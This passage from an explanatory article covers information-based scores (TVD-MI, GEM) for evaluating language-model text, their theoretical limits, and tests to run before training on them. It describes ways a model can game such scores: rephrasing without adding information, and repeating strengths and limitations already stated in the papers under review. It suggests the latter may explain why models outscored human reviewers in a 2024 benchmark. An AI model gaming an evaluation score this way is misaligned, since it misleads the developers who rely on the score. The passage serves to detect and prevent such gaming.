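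The statement-by-statement score has some extra protection. The researchers prove that its average can't exceed the true information, measured by total variation, however poor the evaluating model's yes-or-no answers are. So manipulation can raise the score only by as much as the score had underestimated the information in the original answers.

That could still be a lot. An ideal reader could match most pairs of reviews to the right paper, so the reviews' true information is probably close to the maximum of 1. If honest reviews score 0.5, the theorem allows a gain of almost 0.5.

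### How much information a sample can certify

The number of examples sets a second limit. Robertson and Koyejo build on a 2020 result by David McAllester and Karl Stratos about "distribution-free" methods, which certify a minimum amount of mutual information without assuming anything about how common different answers are. These methods use only which answers recur and how they pair up, not what the words mean.

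Suppose a researcher collects 200 pairs of answers and no answer appears twice. There could be trillions of possible answers, in which case each pair could share a great deal of information, or only a million or so, with no repeats by chance. The sample would look the same either way, so a cautious method can't certify more information than the smaller number of possible answers would allow.

In Robertson and Koyejo's version, the method must be right with probability at least 1 − δ, and k is any whole number. With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, the most that it can certify from N pairs is

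ln(2kN²) nats

For 200 pairs and k = 20, this is

ln(2 × 20 × 200²) = ln(1,600,000) ≈ 14.3 nats

The limit is irrelevant to the cheap-talk experiments with 20 bins, because even full revelation conveys only ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Small-sample error is a much bigger problem there.

Scores for long texts can easily exceed the limit. In one version of the 2024 benchmark, the average GEM scores of 18 language models on 300 papers ranged from about 46 to 62. With 300 pairs and k = 20, a distribution-free method could certify at most 15.1 nats. The scores may still be accurate and rank the models correctly, but they depend on the evaluating model's probabilities, and the sample alone isn't enough to confirm values this large. Collecting more data would hardly help, because certifying 100 nats would take about 8 × 10²⁰ pairs by the same formula.

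Total variation avoids the problem because its scale stops at 1. Putting it into Robertson and Koyejo's general formula gives a limit of

1 − 1/(2kN²)

which is 0.9999994 for 200 pairs and k = 20, so the limit excludes almost nothing.

TVD-MI is also easier to estimate than Shannon information. Robertson (2025) explains in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* that the best possible test for total variation needs only a yes-or-no judgment about each pair, whereas Shannon information also depends on how much more likely one answer makes the other. With 200 genuine and 200 shuffled pairs, a TVD-MI score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04.

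But total variation barely distinguishes between large amounts of information. A sender who fully reveals which of 20 equally likely states is true scores 0.95. With 1.6 million such states, the sender scores 0.9999994, although the message conveys almost five times as many nats.

### Before training on a score

A developer should first run the degradation and manipulation tests on her own kind of text and compare any gain in score with the differences between the models she wants to rank. If rephrasing adds 0.2 to a score and the best and worst models are 0.1 apart, the ranking may mostly reflect writing style.

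Fixed tests aren't enough for training, because a model can find tricks that nobody thought to test. Xu and colleagues recommend adding an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score. In a simple version, a model could rewrite each answer 100 times without adding information and keep the rewrite with the highest score. People could then compare these rewrites with the originals. If the rewrites score much higher but people don't find them any better, training on the score will probably produce more text like them.

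The search should also allow answers to add details from the source, whether or not they are useful. Robertson and Koyejo's guarantee doesn't cover this strategy, and they haven't tested it. It may already have affected GEM scores in the 2024 benchmark, where several large models outscored human reviewers. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the models repeated strengths and limitations already stated in the papers under review. When they gave the evaluating model a list of those points in advance, so that repeating them earned little, the human reviewers scored higher than the models.

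Other tests should add plausible falsehoods to good answers, since a score based on shared content may not drop when they are added. If it doesn't, the developer needs a separate check for accuracy. She should also use reference answers from different sources. The 2024 paper warns that if they all come from GPT-4o, GEM may give GPT-4o the highest score simply because its answers resemble the references.

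If the score passes, a sensible next step is to train a small model on it in a short run. People who can't see the scores should rate samples from several points in the run, and the developer should stop the run if the score keeps rising after the ratings level off.
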